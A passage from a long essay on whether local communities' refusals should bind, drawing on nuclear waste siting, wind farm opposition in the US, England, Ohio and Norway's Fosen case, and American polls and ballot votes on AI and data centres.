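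So far, most of the agreement has come from governors. Oklahoma has promised its residents more of a say than the federal process requires. The State of Oklahoma's *A win for the whole state, not only for energy* states, "Nothing is placed on a community that did not ask for it", and adds that a county or tribe that doesn't volunteer is left alone. In KGOU's *Oklahoma considered for nuclear energy ‘lifecycle innovation campus’* (2026), Kuhika Gupta, a researcher who worked on the state's nuclear study, described a process in which communities would learn about the project before deciding whether to volunteer.

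But the state would sign its host agreement before it picked a town, The Oklahoma City Focal reported in *Oklahoma Moves Closer to Hosting $50 Billion Nuclear Campus* (2026). By the time a county considers the offer, Oklahoma may already have promised to take other states' waste, and its officials will badly need a volunteer. It is also unclear how much say the volunteer's neighbours and towns on the railway line would have.

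Some Oklahomans may not know what they would be volunteering for. The State of Oklahoma's *Questions and answers* says that the campus is not a dumping ground and that storing the country's used fuel "is not what it is for". Yet the state's summary of its *Memorandum of understanding with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2026) lists accepting used fuel and high-level waste from outside Oklahoma among the issues the host agreement has to settle. A careful reader could work this out, because the questions page mentions burying used fuel in deep boreholes and the state has published the memorandum. But someone who read only the short answer would miss one of the main facts, and if they said yes, they would be no better informed than someone who refused because of a false rumour. The Department of Energy didn't plan to publish the states' applications, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Nuclear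 Pitch to States Complicated by Spent Fuel Storage Ask*.

It also matters whether anyone can change their mind. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the initial NLIC selections* (2026) noted that the July memorandums were not firm commitments. The memorandum between the Department of Energy and State of Oklahoma (2026) let either side leave with thirty days' notice if they had no host agreement by 30 September. They were still drafting that agreement in December, so Oklahoma can apparently still withdraw. Its rights after signing will depend on the agreement's terms. In practice, withdrawing will become harder for a state with every cask that arrives, because the waste can leave only if somewhere else will take it. People born near a full repository will have little ability to reverse the decision to host it.

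Officials can also loosen the terms of an earlier agreement. In 1995, the federal government agreed to limit waste shipments to Idaho. Idaho's 2026 memorandum required a host agreement to accept other states' used fuel and called for the two sides to resolve any conflict with the 1995 deal, according to States Newsroom's *New nuclear campus deal* (2026). The lieutenant governor said changing the old agreement wouldn't be a problem. Idaho was not among the three states that advanced in December, but the episode shows that a negotiated condition may do little to protect residents if officials can later trade it away.

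Americans seem to care more about what residents want than about what states want. The Center for Energy, Security, & Society's *Public Views about Storage and Disposal Options for Spent Nuclear Fuel* (2018) reports a 2017 survey on this question. It found that national support for a temporary storage site would probably rise a little if most local residents backed it and the state opposed it, and drop substantially if the state backed it and residents didn't. A governor's approval may therefore carry less political weight than it appears to if there has been no local vote.

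### Does a right to refuse make agreement likelier?

Supporters of consent-based siting often argue that people are more willing to say yes if they can really say no. A commission that President Obama set up recommended the approach in 2012, and Payne thinks it has worked best internationally. Experience in Sweden, Canada and Finland supports this view. The Finnish municipality of Eurajoki had a veto but agreed in 2000 to host a repository, which was due to receive its first used fuel in late 2026 or early 2027. The United States has one deep repository, in New Mexico, for waste from nuclear weapons work. Bowen traces that repository to a written agreement between the state and the federal government.

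Britain has let communities withdraw from the siting process since 2008 and still has no site. The US nuclear waste negotiator also offered communities a way to withdraw in the 1990s and reached no agreement. Switzerland removed its veto and has made more progress than Britain towards a site. The countries are too few and too different to show that a right to refuse causes agreement.

A rival explanation is that communities accept nuclear waste because they already live with the industry. That probably helps, but some places agree without it and others refuse despite it. Östhammar and Eurajoki, which both accepted, already had reactors, the jobs and familiarity that come with them, and used fuel stored nearby. Storuman and Malå had none of these and refused. But Ignace has no nuclear plant and voted yes by a large majority, while South Bruce, within commuting distance of one of the world's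 largest plants, split almost evenly. Cumbria's county council refused even though the county already had the Sellafield nuclear site.

Trust could also explain much of the difference. Swedes and Finns tend to trust their governments, whereas Leavitt wrote that the federal government was not a reliable partner. The effect of trust is hard to separate from that of the right to refuse, because governments and companies earn trust partly by how they respond to refusals. When SKB left Malå after losing the vote by a few points, other municipalities could see that it had accepted a refusal. Utah had learned from Nevada's experience that the federal government could override one.

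The communities that volunteer are also the ones most open to hosting waste, often because they need jobs, so comparing Ignace with Nevada exaggerates how much having a veto changes people's minds. I think this self-selection matters less than it seems, since a country needs only one or two sites.

A developer doesn't have to change minds in a place like Nevada if it can find a willing town like Ignace, and a right to refuse helps it find one. This works only for projects that can be limited to the places that accept them, such as a taxi service but not bookkeeping software.

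Much of the burden of waiting for a volunteer falls on people who never refused anything. The federal government promised to start taking used fuel from power companies in 1998. By September 2020 it had paid them $8 billion in damages for failing to do so, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Civilian Nuclear Waste Disposal* (2020). More than 95,000 metric tons of used fuel and other waste still need a permanent home, Daly and McDermott (2026) reported, and the towns that store it never agreed to keep it indefinitely. Some states also forbid new reactors until there is progress on waste, so the delay may have deprived the country of some low-carbon electricity. However, storage casks have a good safety record, and the harm so far has been mostly financial. Decades of delay would be much harder to defend if people were dying for lack of a repository.

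### Whether overriding fails and whether it is wrong

Yucca Mountain shows that a government's attempt to override a community can fail. People often cite it as proof that governments shouldn't override communities, but that is a different claim. Nevada senator Harry Reid, who later helped block the repository's funding as Senate majority leader, won re-election in 1998 by about 400 votes. If he had lost, the repository might be open today, but whether Congress treated Nevada fairly presumably doesn't depend on the result of that election.

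The argument that overriding Nevada was unfair rests on how Congress chose the site. Congress dropped the second repository, stopped comparing the three candidates for the first, and picked a state with little political power and no reactors. That argument would be the same if Yucca Mountain were now receiving waste. The argument for the override is that Congress answers to the whole country, including Nevadans, and that people in other states also had a claim not to live beside the waste forever. Under the democratic theories that give a town's vote its authority, a larger public can sometimes overrule a smaller one, but only if it treats the smaller one as an equal.

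By that standard, the Swiss have a better case than Congress had. They took the veto from every canton before they knew which one would get the waste, compared the candidate sites on their geology, and left the final decision to a national vote if one is called. Nidwalden could still object that the country removed the veto because Nidwalden had used it. If the Swiss repository opens on time, it will show that a government can succeed without local consent, but the people who live above it may still have had a legitimate objection that other people's votes didn't resolve.

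A company that avoids overriding towns only because doing so tends to fail has no reason to hold back where it would succeed. Nevada could stop a repository because the project needed money from Congress every year for decades. A town that votes against an AI service may have no similar way to stop it, particularly if the service runs on computers elsewhere and is available as soon as the company switches it on.

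## Does refusing a wind farm lose its force because others bear the cost?

The delay over nuclear waste has mostly cost money, but refusing a wind farm can damage people's health. Turbines burn no fuel, so their power is very cheap once they are running, and grid operators generally use it before power from coal or gas. Without the turbines, coal and gas plants run longer. Their carbon dioxide warms everyone's climate, and their soot harms people who live near them or downwind, while the people who refused the turbines may live far from any power plant.

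### Who opposes wind farms

Stokes, Franzblau and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and predictors of wind energy opposition in North America*, studied 1,184 wind projects in the United States and 231 in Canada between 2000 and 2016. They gathered almost 36,000 newspaper articles and had students search them for protests, lawsuits, attempts to block a project through legislation or permits, and hostile letters to the editor. A project counted as opposed if at least three articles described opposition to it. By this measure, 17 percent of the American projects and 18 percent of the Canadian ones faced opposition. The rates rose over time, reaching 19 and 21 percent from 2009 to 2016.

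Few people seem to have protested. Where newspapers gave a number, the median protest had 23 people in the United States and 34 in Canada. Stokes and colleagues concluded that small groups were blocking clean energy. But the figures cover only about 70 American and 30 Canadian projects, and they count only people who turned up. Many more may have agreed with the protesters but stayed at home. In Richland County, Ohio, about 12,000 people voted in May 2026 to keep a ban on large wind and solar farms.

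Opposition was more common in whiter parts of the United States. The areas around opposed projects were on average 89 percent white and 6 percent Hispanic, compared with 81 and 13 percent around unopposed projects. In Canada, opposition was more common in richer areas, where the median household income was about C$73,000, compared with C$67,000 elsewhere.

Fossil fuel plants in the United States tend to be near poorer communities and communities of color. If a whiter or wealthier place blocks a wind farm, those plants stay open longer, and the people living near them breathe the pollution. Stokes and colleagues call this *energy privilege*. On this view, a successful refusal moves a burden from people with the time and money to fight a project onto people who may never have heard of it.

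The charge is plausible, but the study supports only part of it. The paper often refers to "wealthier, Whiter communities", yet neither country showed both patterns. Income made almost no difference in the United States, and nearly everyone living near a Canadian wind project was white. The researchers also ran the names of American opponents through software that guesses race, which gave a 92 percent chance that an opponent was white. The population around the projects was already 89 percent white. Experts disagreed about how much the findings on race mean, according to Inside Climate News' *Is Race a Major Factor Behind Opposition to Wind Farms?*

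More importantly, the study didn't trace any pollution, so it doesn't show which plants ran more because a particular wind farm wasn't built, or who lived beside them. Its American data also lean towards projects that were close to completion, so many of the opposed projects probably went ahead. To check for this, the researchers added 25 opposed projects from another source, all but one cancelled, and found that the cancelled ones were in areas that averaged 95 percent white. That fits their argument, but the sample is small.

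### How much wind power refusals stop

Columbia Law School's Sabin Center for Climate Change Law counts local restrictions on renewable energy every year. Webb and Norman (2026), in *Opposition to Renewable Energy Facilities in the United States*, found at least 888 state and local restrictions by the end of 2025, and 567 projects that had faced significant local opposition. The Sabin Center's *Widespread Local Opposition, Often Driven by Misinformation, Continues to Hamper Renewable Energy* adds that 865 of the restrictions were local and that 416 applied only to wind. Developers had cancelled about 40 percent of the contested projects, though not always because of the opposition. The number of restrictions is much higher than the year before, partly because the center got better at finding older rules. The center isn't neutral, since it arranges free legal help for residents who support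 renewable projects, but it acknowledges these limits.

Another count is much more favourable to wind and solar. UMass Amherst reported on a study of 460 projects reviewed by state regulators in 19 states, who approved nine out of ten. The two counts can both be right, because developers often don't apply where they expect a county to refuse, and projects that never reach the regulator can't lower the approval rate. An earlier edition of the Columbia report, which the Sabin Center (2025) summarised, reported that at least 30 percent of large wind and solar projects were cancelled during siting between 2018 and 2023, largely because of local opposition and rules.

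When a county refuses a wind farm, the developer may build somewhere else and still supply the grid. *'Volatile place.' New laws thwart Ohio renewables* (Tomich, 2021) reports that one large developer said it had about 100 megawatts under or near construction in Ohio and ten times as much in neighbouring Indiana. If a refused wind farm goes up a hundred miles away on the same grid, the people beside the coal plant lose little. They lose much more when hundreds of places refuse and developers run out of good sites. So the harm from one county's refusal depends on what other counties do, and each county can truthfully say that its own refusal hardly matters.

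### The social gap

More than 80 percent of Americans favoured expanding wind power in a 2016 poll that Stokes and colleagues cite, yet one project in five was meeting opposition. Derek Bell, Tim Gray and Claire Haggett named this mismatch the *social gap* in 2005 and offered three explanations for it. They were writing about Britain, where about 80 percent of people supported wind energy but developers had built only a quarter of the capacity they had contracts for.

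The first explanation is a *democratic deficit*. Most people near the site may want the wind farm, but the minority who don't write the letters and go to the meetings. If so, the public hasn't refused, and a vote would show that. The protest figures fit this explanation but can't prove it.

Another is *qualified support*. Someone can favour wind power as long as it doesn't spoil a valued landscape or kill too many birds. If a pollster asks her only "Do you support wind energy?", she will say yes. When she later opposes a project that doesn't meet her conditions, she hasn't changed her mind or put herself first.

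The last is self-interest. A resident wants turbines built, but near someone else. This is what people usually mean by NIMBY ("not in my backyard").

Critics of the "NIMBY" (not in my back yard) label think it misdescribes most opponents of wind farms. Maarten Wolsink, a Dutch geographer, argued that few opponents fit the definition, because many dislike wind farms everywhere or object to how the developer behaved. Patrick Devine-Wright, a British researcher, proposed in 2009 that many are defending a place they are attached to. The label also gives developers an excuse to dismiss objectors as selfish without finding out whether the turbines are too close to their homes.

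I think the critics are right about motives, but motives matter less here than the critics suggest. If a child living beside a coal plant has asthma because objectors turned down a wind farm, the asthma is just as bad whether they were selfish or loved the hills. A better motive can make an objector less blameworthy, but it doesn't reduce the harm her refusal does to other people.

### Whether a share in the project changes minds

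If many objections concern how a developer treats people, treating them better should reduce opposition. Stokes and colleagues found some support for this. Among American projects, 28 percent of those without opposition had some form of community ownership, compared with 19 percent of those with opposition. Community ownership usually means sharing profits well beyond the rent paid to landowners. Based on these figures, about 12 percent of community-owned projects met opposition, compared with 18 percent of the rest.

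That difference is modest, and ownership may not explain all of it, because residents are more likely to invest in a project they already like. In 2010, Charles Warren and Malcolm McFadyen compared two places in south-west Scotland. People on Gigha, an island whose residents owned its turbines, were more positive about wind power than people in nearby Kintyre, where companies owned them, but most people in Kintyre weren't hostile either. Owning part of a wind farm also differs from accepting payment to host a project, as the Swiss were asked to do with nuclear waste, because an owner usually has some control over it.

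The evidence on early involvement comes mostly from surveys. Stokes and colleagues cite research in which residents saw more benefit in a wind farm if they thought the planning had been fair, and other work that recommends involving people as early as possible. They did not measure fairness themselves.

Ontario's Liberal government introduced generous support for wind power and removed local opponents' ability to block projects. By the paper's count, about 37 percent of Ontario's projects then faced opposition, compared with around 6 percent in the rest of Canada. Ontario was also building faster than other provinces, so the loss of local power can't explain the whole difference. But people who couldn't stop a project through the planning system evidently found other ways to fight it.

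### Two places that strengthened refusal

England and Ohio went the other way and gave local objectors more power.

In June 2015 the British government told English councils to approve a wind farm only if the local plan marked the site as suitable and the developer had fully addressed the affected community's concerns, so that the community backed the proposal. Few local plans marked any sites. Councils could also read the second condition as letting a few objectors stop a project that most of their neighbours wanted, which is close to an individual veto.

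In the early 2010s, developers added a few hundred megawatts of wind capacity a year in England. Wind farms that already had permission kept opening for a while, and then building almost stopped. The Guardian reported in May 2023 that England had gained two turbines over roughly the previous year, totaling about one megawatt. Ministers loosened the test that September, saying councils should consider the whole community's views and not just a small minority's. A new government abolished the special tests in July 2024, within days of taking office.

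Subsidies for new onshore wind ended around the time of the 2015 rule, so the rule wasn't the only cause of the collapse. Scotland, which sets its own planning policy, kept building. Some of the wind power that England refused may have gone there, although the cables that bring Scottish power south have limited capacity.

Ohio's Senate Bill 52, which took effect in October 2021, lets county commissioners refuse wind and solar farms, as Fleeson (2025) explains in *S.B. 52 and Local Utility Regulation*. Commissioners can close all or part of a county's unincorporated land to wind farms of five megawatts or more and to solar farms of 50 megawatts or more. They can also ban a single project or shrink its boundaries if they act within 90 days of a public meeting about it. If they close an area, residents have 30 days to force a referendum by collecting signatures equal to 8 percent of the county's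 vote in the last election for governor. The state's Power Siting Board, which licenses power plants, can't accept an application for a project in a closed area. For projects elsewhere, two local representatives join the board and vote on the application.

Cleanview's *Wind farms in Ohio* (2026) lists eight wind farms that opened in the four years before 2022, with a total capacity of 500 megawatts. Two more, totaling 145 megawatts, have opened in the nearly five years since. Senate Bill 52, which gave counties a veto, does not explain the whole drop, because Ohio's wind industry was already in deep trouble. A 2014 law had required developers to put turbines at least 1,125 feet from the nearest property line, and Tomich reported that regulators had approved only one new onshore wind farm under it by August 2021.

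The newer law probably matters more for solar power. Kowalski reports in *Ohio has blocked a lot of wind and solar* that the siting board has rejected eight solar projects since 2021, often citing opposition from local governments, and that developers withdrew five more. Together, these projects would have supplied about 2.1 gigawatts. The board has approved 49 solar projects totaling 9.25 gigawatts, but only about a third of those applications came after the law took effect. An analyst at the research firm Rhodium Group estimated that the wind and solar projects Ohio has blocked since 2014 would have prevented 7.1 million metric tons of carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuel plants.

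Senate Bill 52 lets counties refuse wind farms but not gas, coal or nuclear plants. If the law were meant to protect people from burdens they hadn't accepted, this would be backwards, because a coal plant harms its neighbours' health far more than a wind farm does. The exemption makes refusals more likely to shift pollution onto other people, and leaves those people without the same right to refuse.

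### The vote in Richland County

Kowalski reports in *Resident-led campaign fails to reverse Ohio county's ban on renewables* that more than three dozen Ohio counties restrict wind, solar or both. Richland County's commissioners banned most large renewable projects in 11 of its 18 townships in July 2025. Opponents collected enough signatures for a referendum, but in May 2026 voters kept the ban by 53 percent to 47, with a turnout of 30 percent.

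The result may not reflect what voters wanted. Under Senate Bill 52, the ballot asks whether the commissioners' resolution should take effect, so people who wanted to allow wind and solar had to vote no. *Confusing ballot wording may have tipped Ohio vote on renewables ban* (Kowalski, 2026) covers an exit poll of 1,193 voters described by Graham Diedrich, a doctoral student at the University of Michigan. About one in five seemed to have voted against their stated preference. After Diedrich's model corrected for this, 54 percent were for lifting the ban. The analysis is early, includes only voters who agreed to answer questions, and doesn't change the legal result.

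A voter who ticks the wrong box may understand wind power well and not have refused it, which is a different problem from believing a false claim about turbines. There was also misinformation. A leader of the repeal campaign said the other side had warned that lifting the ban would let projects flood in, when in fact the county would have gone back to judging most of them one by one. The campaign for the ban took money from groups with ties to promoters of natural gas, which competes with wind and solar.

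Richland County's refusal also hurts some of its own residents. Farmers who wanted to lease land for turbines can't, and the county gives up the jobs and tax revenue. Holm (2026), in *The Pathway to a Just Transition Grows Steeper*, argues that local restrictions keep the energy transition away from the communities that would benefit most economically.

### The herders at Fosen

On the Fosen peninsula in central Norway, the people who objected to wind turbines were the ones who would bear the burden of supplying everyone else's electricity. Two groups of Sámi reindeer herders, Sør-Fosen sijte and Nord-Fosen siida, graze their animals there. Each group has three families, who together keep about 1,050 reindeer. From January until around Easter, the reindeer live on lichen. They can reach it most easily on high ridges where the wind blows the snow away, and those ridges are also good places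 for turbines.

Norway's energy regulator licensed wind farms at Roan and Storheia in 2010, and the ministry rejected the herders' appeals in 2013. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Norway*, the company began building while the case was still in court, and in 2018 a UN committee on racial discrimination urged Norway to stop construction. Roan opened in 2019 with 71 turbines and Storheia in 2020 with 80.

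An appeal court found that the reindeer would avoid the turbines, that the winter pasture was in practice lost, and that this threatened the survival of herding on Fosen. It still let the licences stand, because the company could pay for the herders to feed their animals in winter. It set the compensation at about 44.6 million kroner for each group of herders.

The Supreme Court of Norway disagreed in *HR-2021-1975-S* (2021). It relied on Article 27 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects minorities' right to enjoy their own culture. The judges held that a project violates Article 27 if it has a "substantive, negative impact" on that enjoyment. The authorities had changed parts of the plan after consulting the herders, which counted in Norway's favour, but consultation couldn't make a project with such serious effects lawful. The ruling was unanimous and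 invalidated the licences, as ArcticToday reported in *Two Norway wind farms lose their licenses*.

The company argued that the court should weigh the herders' loss against society's need for clean power. The judges refused, because Article 27's protection would be useless if the majority could set it aside whenever it had a legitimate need. They accepted that a court might have to balance Article 27 against another basic right, such as a right to a healthy environment, if the two conflicted. They saw no such conflict at Fosen, because the regulator had considered several sites in the region and, as far as the court could tell, Norway could have built wind farms in places that would have hurt the herders less.

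The turbines kept running. The government apologised to the herders in March 2023, and mediation began the next month. Under the settlement in the Norwegian Ministry of Energy's *Agreement between Sør-Fosen Sijte and Fosen Vind* (2023), the Storheia turbines stay until the licence ends, and the company can't apply to extend it without the herders' consent. The company pays towards reindeer herding, and the state agreed to look for more winter pasture outside the district, aiming to have it ready for winter 2026/27. Nord-Fosen accepted similar terms in March 2024. The company at Roan will pay it seven million kroner a year until 2043, according to Aneo's *Agreement on an amicable settlement in Nord-Fosen*.

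Norway's national human rights institution thought the first agreement seemed to repair the violation, and Leif Arne Jåma, who leads the Sør-Fosen group, said it secured herding there for generations. I find it hard to call this a clear win for the herders' refusal. They got a veto over what happens after the licence ends, but they negotiated while the turbines were already running, when refusing could no longer restore the winters they had lost.

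The company side also disputes how firmly all the herders had refused. Aneo's *Facts about the "Fosen Case"* says the Nord-Fosen herders stated in writing before construction that they did not contest the validity of the Roan licence, and that only the amount of compensation was unsettled. If so, their later challenge looks more like a withdrawal of consent than a refusal. But this doesn't affect the court's finding about the harm, and the Sør-Fosen herders had contested the Storheia licence from the start.

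### When a cost to others weakens a refusal

A refusal protects the people who refuse from a burden, which is a reason to respect it, but it may also leave a burden on others, which is a reason not to. The burden on others counts for more if they had no vote, because nobody accountable to them took part in the decision. So a refusal should carry the most weight when the project would burden the people who refuse it, and the least when they shift a burden onto people with no vote.

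The refusal at Fosen carries a lot of weight. Six South Sámi families stood to lose their livelihood and much of their culture, while everyone would share the electricity. The South Sámi are also too few to win a national vote, so they couldn't rely on the majority to protect them.

A comfortable American town that turns away turbines to protect its view is near the other end. Noise and the loss of a view are real harms, but breathing soot for years is much worse. The people beside the coal plant may live in another state and can't vote in the town's elections. The town's refusal is weak if it keeps the plant running longer, and considerably stronger if the developer can build the same turbines elsewhere.

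England and Ohio are harder to classify, because people there who lost clean power could vote for the governments that made the rules. Before the 2015 election, the Conservatives promised to give local people the final say on wind farms, and they won. English voters who wanted more turbines lost fairly. People in Pennsylvania, downwind of Ohio, had no such vote, and neither did people abroad or not yet born who will live with the extra warming.

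The principle gives no clear answer when both burdens are heavy. Suppose Fosen had been the only place in Norway where turbines could go. Building them would still end the herders' way of life, but without them people would die. The Supreme Court left that case open. Its ruling does suggest a sensible first step, which is to ask whether others could get the benefit without burdening the people refusing.

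A more general objection is that nearly every refusal burdens someone. A woman who declines to donate a kidney leaves a stranger on dialysis. If burdens on others were enough to override a refusal, she could hardly refuse, and neither could anyone else whose body, land or labour might be useful.

The usual reply is that failing to provide a benefit is different from causing a harm. The woman didn't damage the stranger's kidneys. Jacobson might have given somebody smallpox, which is why the law could fine him but doesn't fine people who keep both kidneys. On this view, a county that refuses a wind farm has only declined to help, and the harm is caused by the power company that burns the coal.

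That excuses the county too easily, because its residents use electricity. If they use power from the coal plant and refuse the turbines that would replace it, they help cause its pollution, and the plant's neighbours can fairly complain about them. Stokes and colleagues cite related research showing that white Americans' consumption causes pollution that falls mostly on Black and Hispanic people. The herders at Fosen are in a different position. They use only a tiny fraction of the electricity that 151 turbines produce, and Norway gets most of its power from dams, so their refusal wouldn't have kept a Norwegian coal plant open.

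The distinction also doesn't excuse every failure to help. If a town could save lives elsewhere with almost no sacrifice, most people would think it should, even if it had done nothing to endanger those lives. But a duty to help usually requires less sacrifice than a duty not to harm.

The imagined town's vote against driverless taxis gave equal weight to no-voters on both sides of this distinction. About fifteen of the twenty injuries a year would happen to people who hadn't voted no, and human drivers would cause them. A no-voter who drives to work every day adds to that danger, much as the county that uses coal power adds to the pollution. A no-voter who only walks has turned down a safety measure but isn't putting anyone at risk, so the fifteen have less of a complaint against her.

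## Has the public refused AI, and is its refusal informed?

No country has held a referendum on AI, so the evidence on whether the public has refused it comes from polls, local votes on data centres, petitions and people's behaviour. Much of this isn't refusal in the strict sense, because nobody had put a proposal to the people answering. Richland County's voters, by contrast, were voting on a specific ban, even if some ticked the wrong box. Most of the evidence on AI is American.

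### What Americans tell pollsters

Most polls measure worry about AI, but people who worry that AI will go wrong may not object to it if it goes well. In November 2026 the polling firm Blue Rose Research asked just over 2,000 Americans about futures that AI companies describe as success. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo 2026) reports that 65 percent opposed a world without work and 20 percent welcomed one. Sixty-eight percent wanted humans to make all major decisions, and 59 percent did not want to live in a world run by superintelligent AI, which surpasses people at nearly everything. Fifty-eight percent said they would push a button to stop AI from advancing.

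Teslo concludes that Americans are rejecting "AI gone right". That may be true of many, but the questions were about whole societies, and respondents had to imagine most of the details. Someone who assumed that a world without work would leave people with no income wasn't rejecting a good outcome. The button was also imaginary, so respondents gave up nothing by pressing it.

The sample may also be a weakness. In an earlier report, *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026), Blue Rose says it finds respondents through online panels, which are usually open to anyone who signs up. Roser's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026) leaves such polls out of its comparison of AI surveys because they can be badly wrong. One opt-in poll found that 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. Pew put the same question to a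 randomly recruited panel and got 3 percent.

In *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank partly funded by technology companies, criticized the earlier Blue Rose report for its leading questions. It also complained that the report emphasized the 69 percent who thought superintelligent AI would be mostly harmful and buried a much more even result, that 44 percent were optimistic about AI's future and 41 percent pessimistic. Those criticisms concern a different survey, but they are a good reason to check the November figures against other pollsters' figures.

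Roser compared five surveys, all based on random samples, and in each one more Americans were negative about AI than positive. In Pew's survey, 52 percent were more concerned than excited, 9 percent were more excited than concerned, and 37 percent were equally concerned and excited.

In polls, most Americans say they want AI development to slow down. In October 2026, 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast, 27 percent thought the pace about right and 8 percent thought it too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 47 percent wanted companies to slow down, and 30 percent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate the systems' safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to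 slow development but not stop it.

In Quinnipiac's poll, only 30 percent chose to stop, and only temporarily, whereas 58 percent would press Blue Rose's button. The polls offered different alternatives, which probably explains much of the gap. Someone who would press the button rather than carry on as now may really want a slower and safer version of AI. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86 percent supported making companies meet independent safety standards even if that delayed them. People who answer this way are refusing AI only until companies meet the standards, so their answers are weak evidence that they would refuse AI already known to be safe and beneficial. The 65 percent who don't want a world without work therefore matter more here than the larger numbers who want safety rules.

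In a September 2026 poll of 1,502 registered voters, voters of both parties said the American public should decide AI's future, not Silicon Valley billionaires (Gold, 2026, *The public wants a say in AI development*). The poll was for a new organisation founded by Alex Bores, a politician whose run for Congress the AI industry had opposed, and few people would choose billionaires over the public in any poll. The same voters ranked AI last of 13 issues they cared about. In March, Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026) had put AI 30th of 40 issues, though it was rising faster than any other. People can refuse something that isn't their main concern, but many of these opinions may be lightly held.

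The other poll was about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. According to Cappelletti's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), the bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause development of the most advanced systems until a new federal department had written safety rules. After that, developers would need federal approval to deploy advanced AI, and some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the bill. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reports that 68 percent supported it and 25 percent opposed it, with 63 percent support among Republicans. The article mentions no outside funder.

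This poll comes closer to measuring refusal than a question about feelings does, because voters were responding to a real proposal that Congress could adopt. But the results came out two weeks before Sanders and Casar unveiled the bill, so the respondents were judging a summary. The bill is also unlikely to pass.

Americans also distinguish between uses of AI. In YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), 59 percent opposed letting AI give definitive diagnoses or treatment plans and 18 percent supported it, but 39 percent supported letting it give investment advice and 34 percent opposed it. *Americans See AI's Promise. They Just Don't Trust It* (Weimer, 2026) reports another YouGov poll in which a majority agreed that AI would open up new possibilities and alleviate suffering. In a survey of likely voters aged 18 to 39 for the Heartland Institute (2025), a free-market think tank, 41 percent supported letting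 advanced AI control most public policy decisions. That is hard to reconcile with the 68 percent of adults who told Blue Rose that humans should make every major decision. The age difference may explain part of the gap, but answers about such remote possibilities also depend heavily on how the pollster describes them.

People outside the United States are often more positive about AI. Pew surveyed 25 countries in 2025 and found that half of Americans were more concerned than excited about it, compared with 16 percent of South Koreans. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83 percent of respondents in China and 80 percent in Indonesia thought AI products did more good than harm, compared with 39 percent of Americans. Ipsos polls online, so its Chinese and Indonesian samples lean towards educated city-dwellers, but that probably doesn't explain a gap of 40 points. GovAI's *What does the public think about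 AI* warns against generalising from American and British surveys. If Americans have refused AI, they have refused it only for themselves, yet a US ban on developing it would also deprive Indonesians who want it of some of its benefits.

### What voters refused on 3 November

The votes on data centres are real refusals. Voters in 10 states considered 41 local measures on 3 November 2026, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Data centres lost on all but one, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). Twenty-one of the measures were in Ohio, where Conneaut and three other towns banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, and Granville, Piqua and three others banned all data centres. The Ohio bans are binding on developers, unlike the advisory votes in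 Illinois.

Voters refused a kind of building, the data centre, for reasons that could all apply to a steel mill too. Trapnell reports that they worried about demand for water and electricity, the amount of land, and the noise of cooling systems and generators. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, links the results to anger over utility bills and pollution. When Quinnipiac asked in March about an AI data centre in people's own community, 65 percent were opposed, and the leading reasons were electricity costs (72 percent) and water (64 percent), according to Texas Scorecard (2026).

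Others were angry about who pays. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) cites an estimate that Texas's sales tax exemption for data centres will cost the state about $3.3 billion. An organiser in El Paso told Ruddock that rural Texans had noticed the same politicians closing their schools for lack of money. This is an objection to the terms of the deal, so better terms might resolve it.

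Opposition to AI itself probably explains some of the votes against data centres. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, lists the economic impact of AI among voters' concerns. People who dislike AI can't vote on it directly, so some may vote against the buildings that run it. The results don't distinguish these voters from people who like AI but worry about their electricity bills. A vote on a data centre that generated its own power and used no local water would show more clearly how many people object to AI.

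NIMBYism doesn't explain much of the opposition either. In a survey for the campaign group Climate Power in February 2026, Blue Rose Research found that 52 percent opposed data centres near anywhere people live, while only 8 percent opposed them just in their own community. By those figures, only about one opponent in eight objected solely to having data centres in their own community. But the question was about residential areas, so many of the 52 percent might accept a data centre in a desert.

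A local ban on data centers doesn't stop AI. A resident of Piqua can vote for the ban and ask a chatbot for a recipe that evening, and a data center in another county will process the request. She is partly responsible for a burden that others bear, like a county that rejects wind turbines but keeps using coal power.

### A declaration and a strike

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns about the risks of advanced AI, published a one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably. The more than 100,000 signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon.

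The two conditions are separate. Even if scientists all agreed that superintelligence was safe, the prohibition would stand until the public wanted it lifted. The signatories would therefore give the public a veto over a technology that might by then be known to be beneficial. Under the usual rules, a company may build a new system unless somebody stops it. Under the statement, it would need the public's approval first, as a surgeon needs a patient's consent, so the public's silence would be enough to keep the prohibition in place.

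The statement doesn't define buy-in, so it's unclear whether a bare majority in a poll would be enough or whether every large country would need a referendum. The answer would also depend on whether China's public counts along with America's. The signatures don't show whether the public has refused, since the signatories are self-selected and make up roughly one in 80,000 people worldwide.

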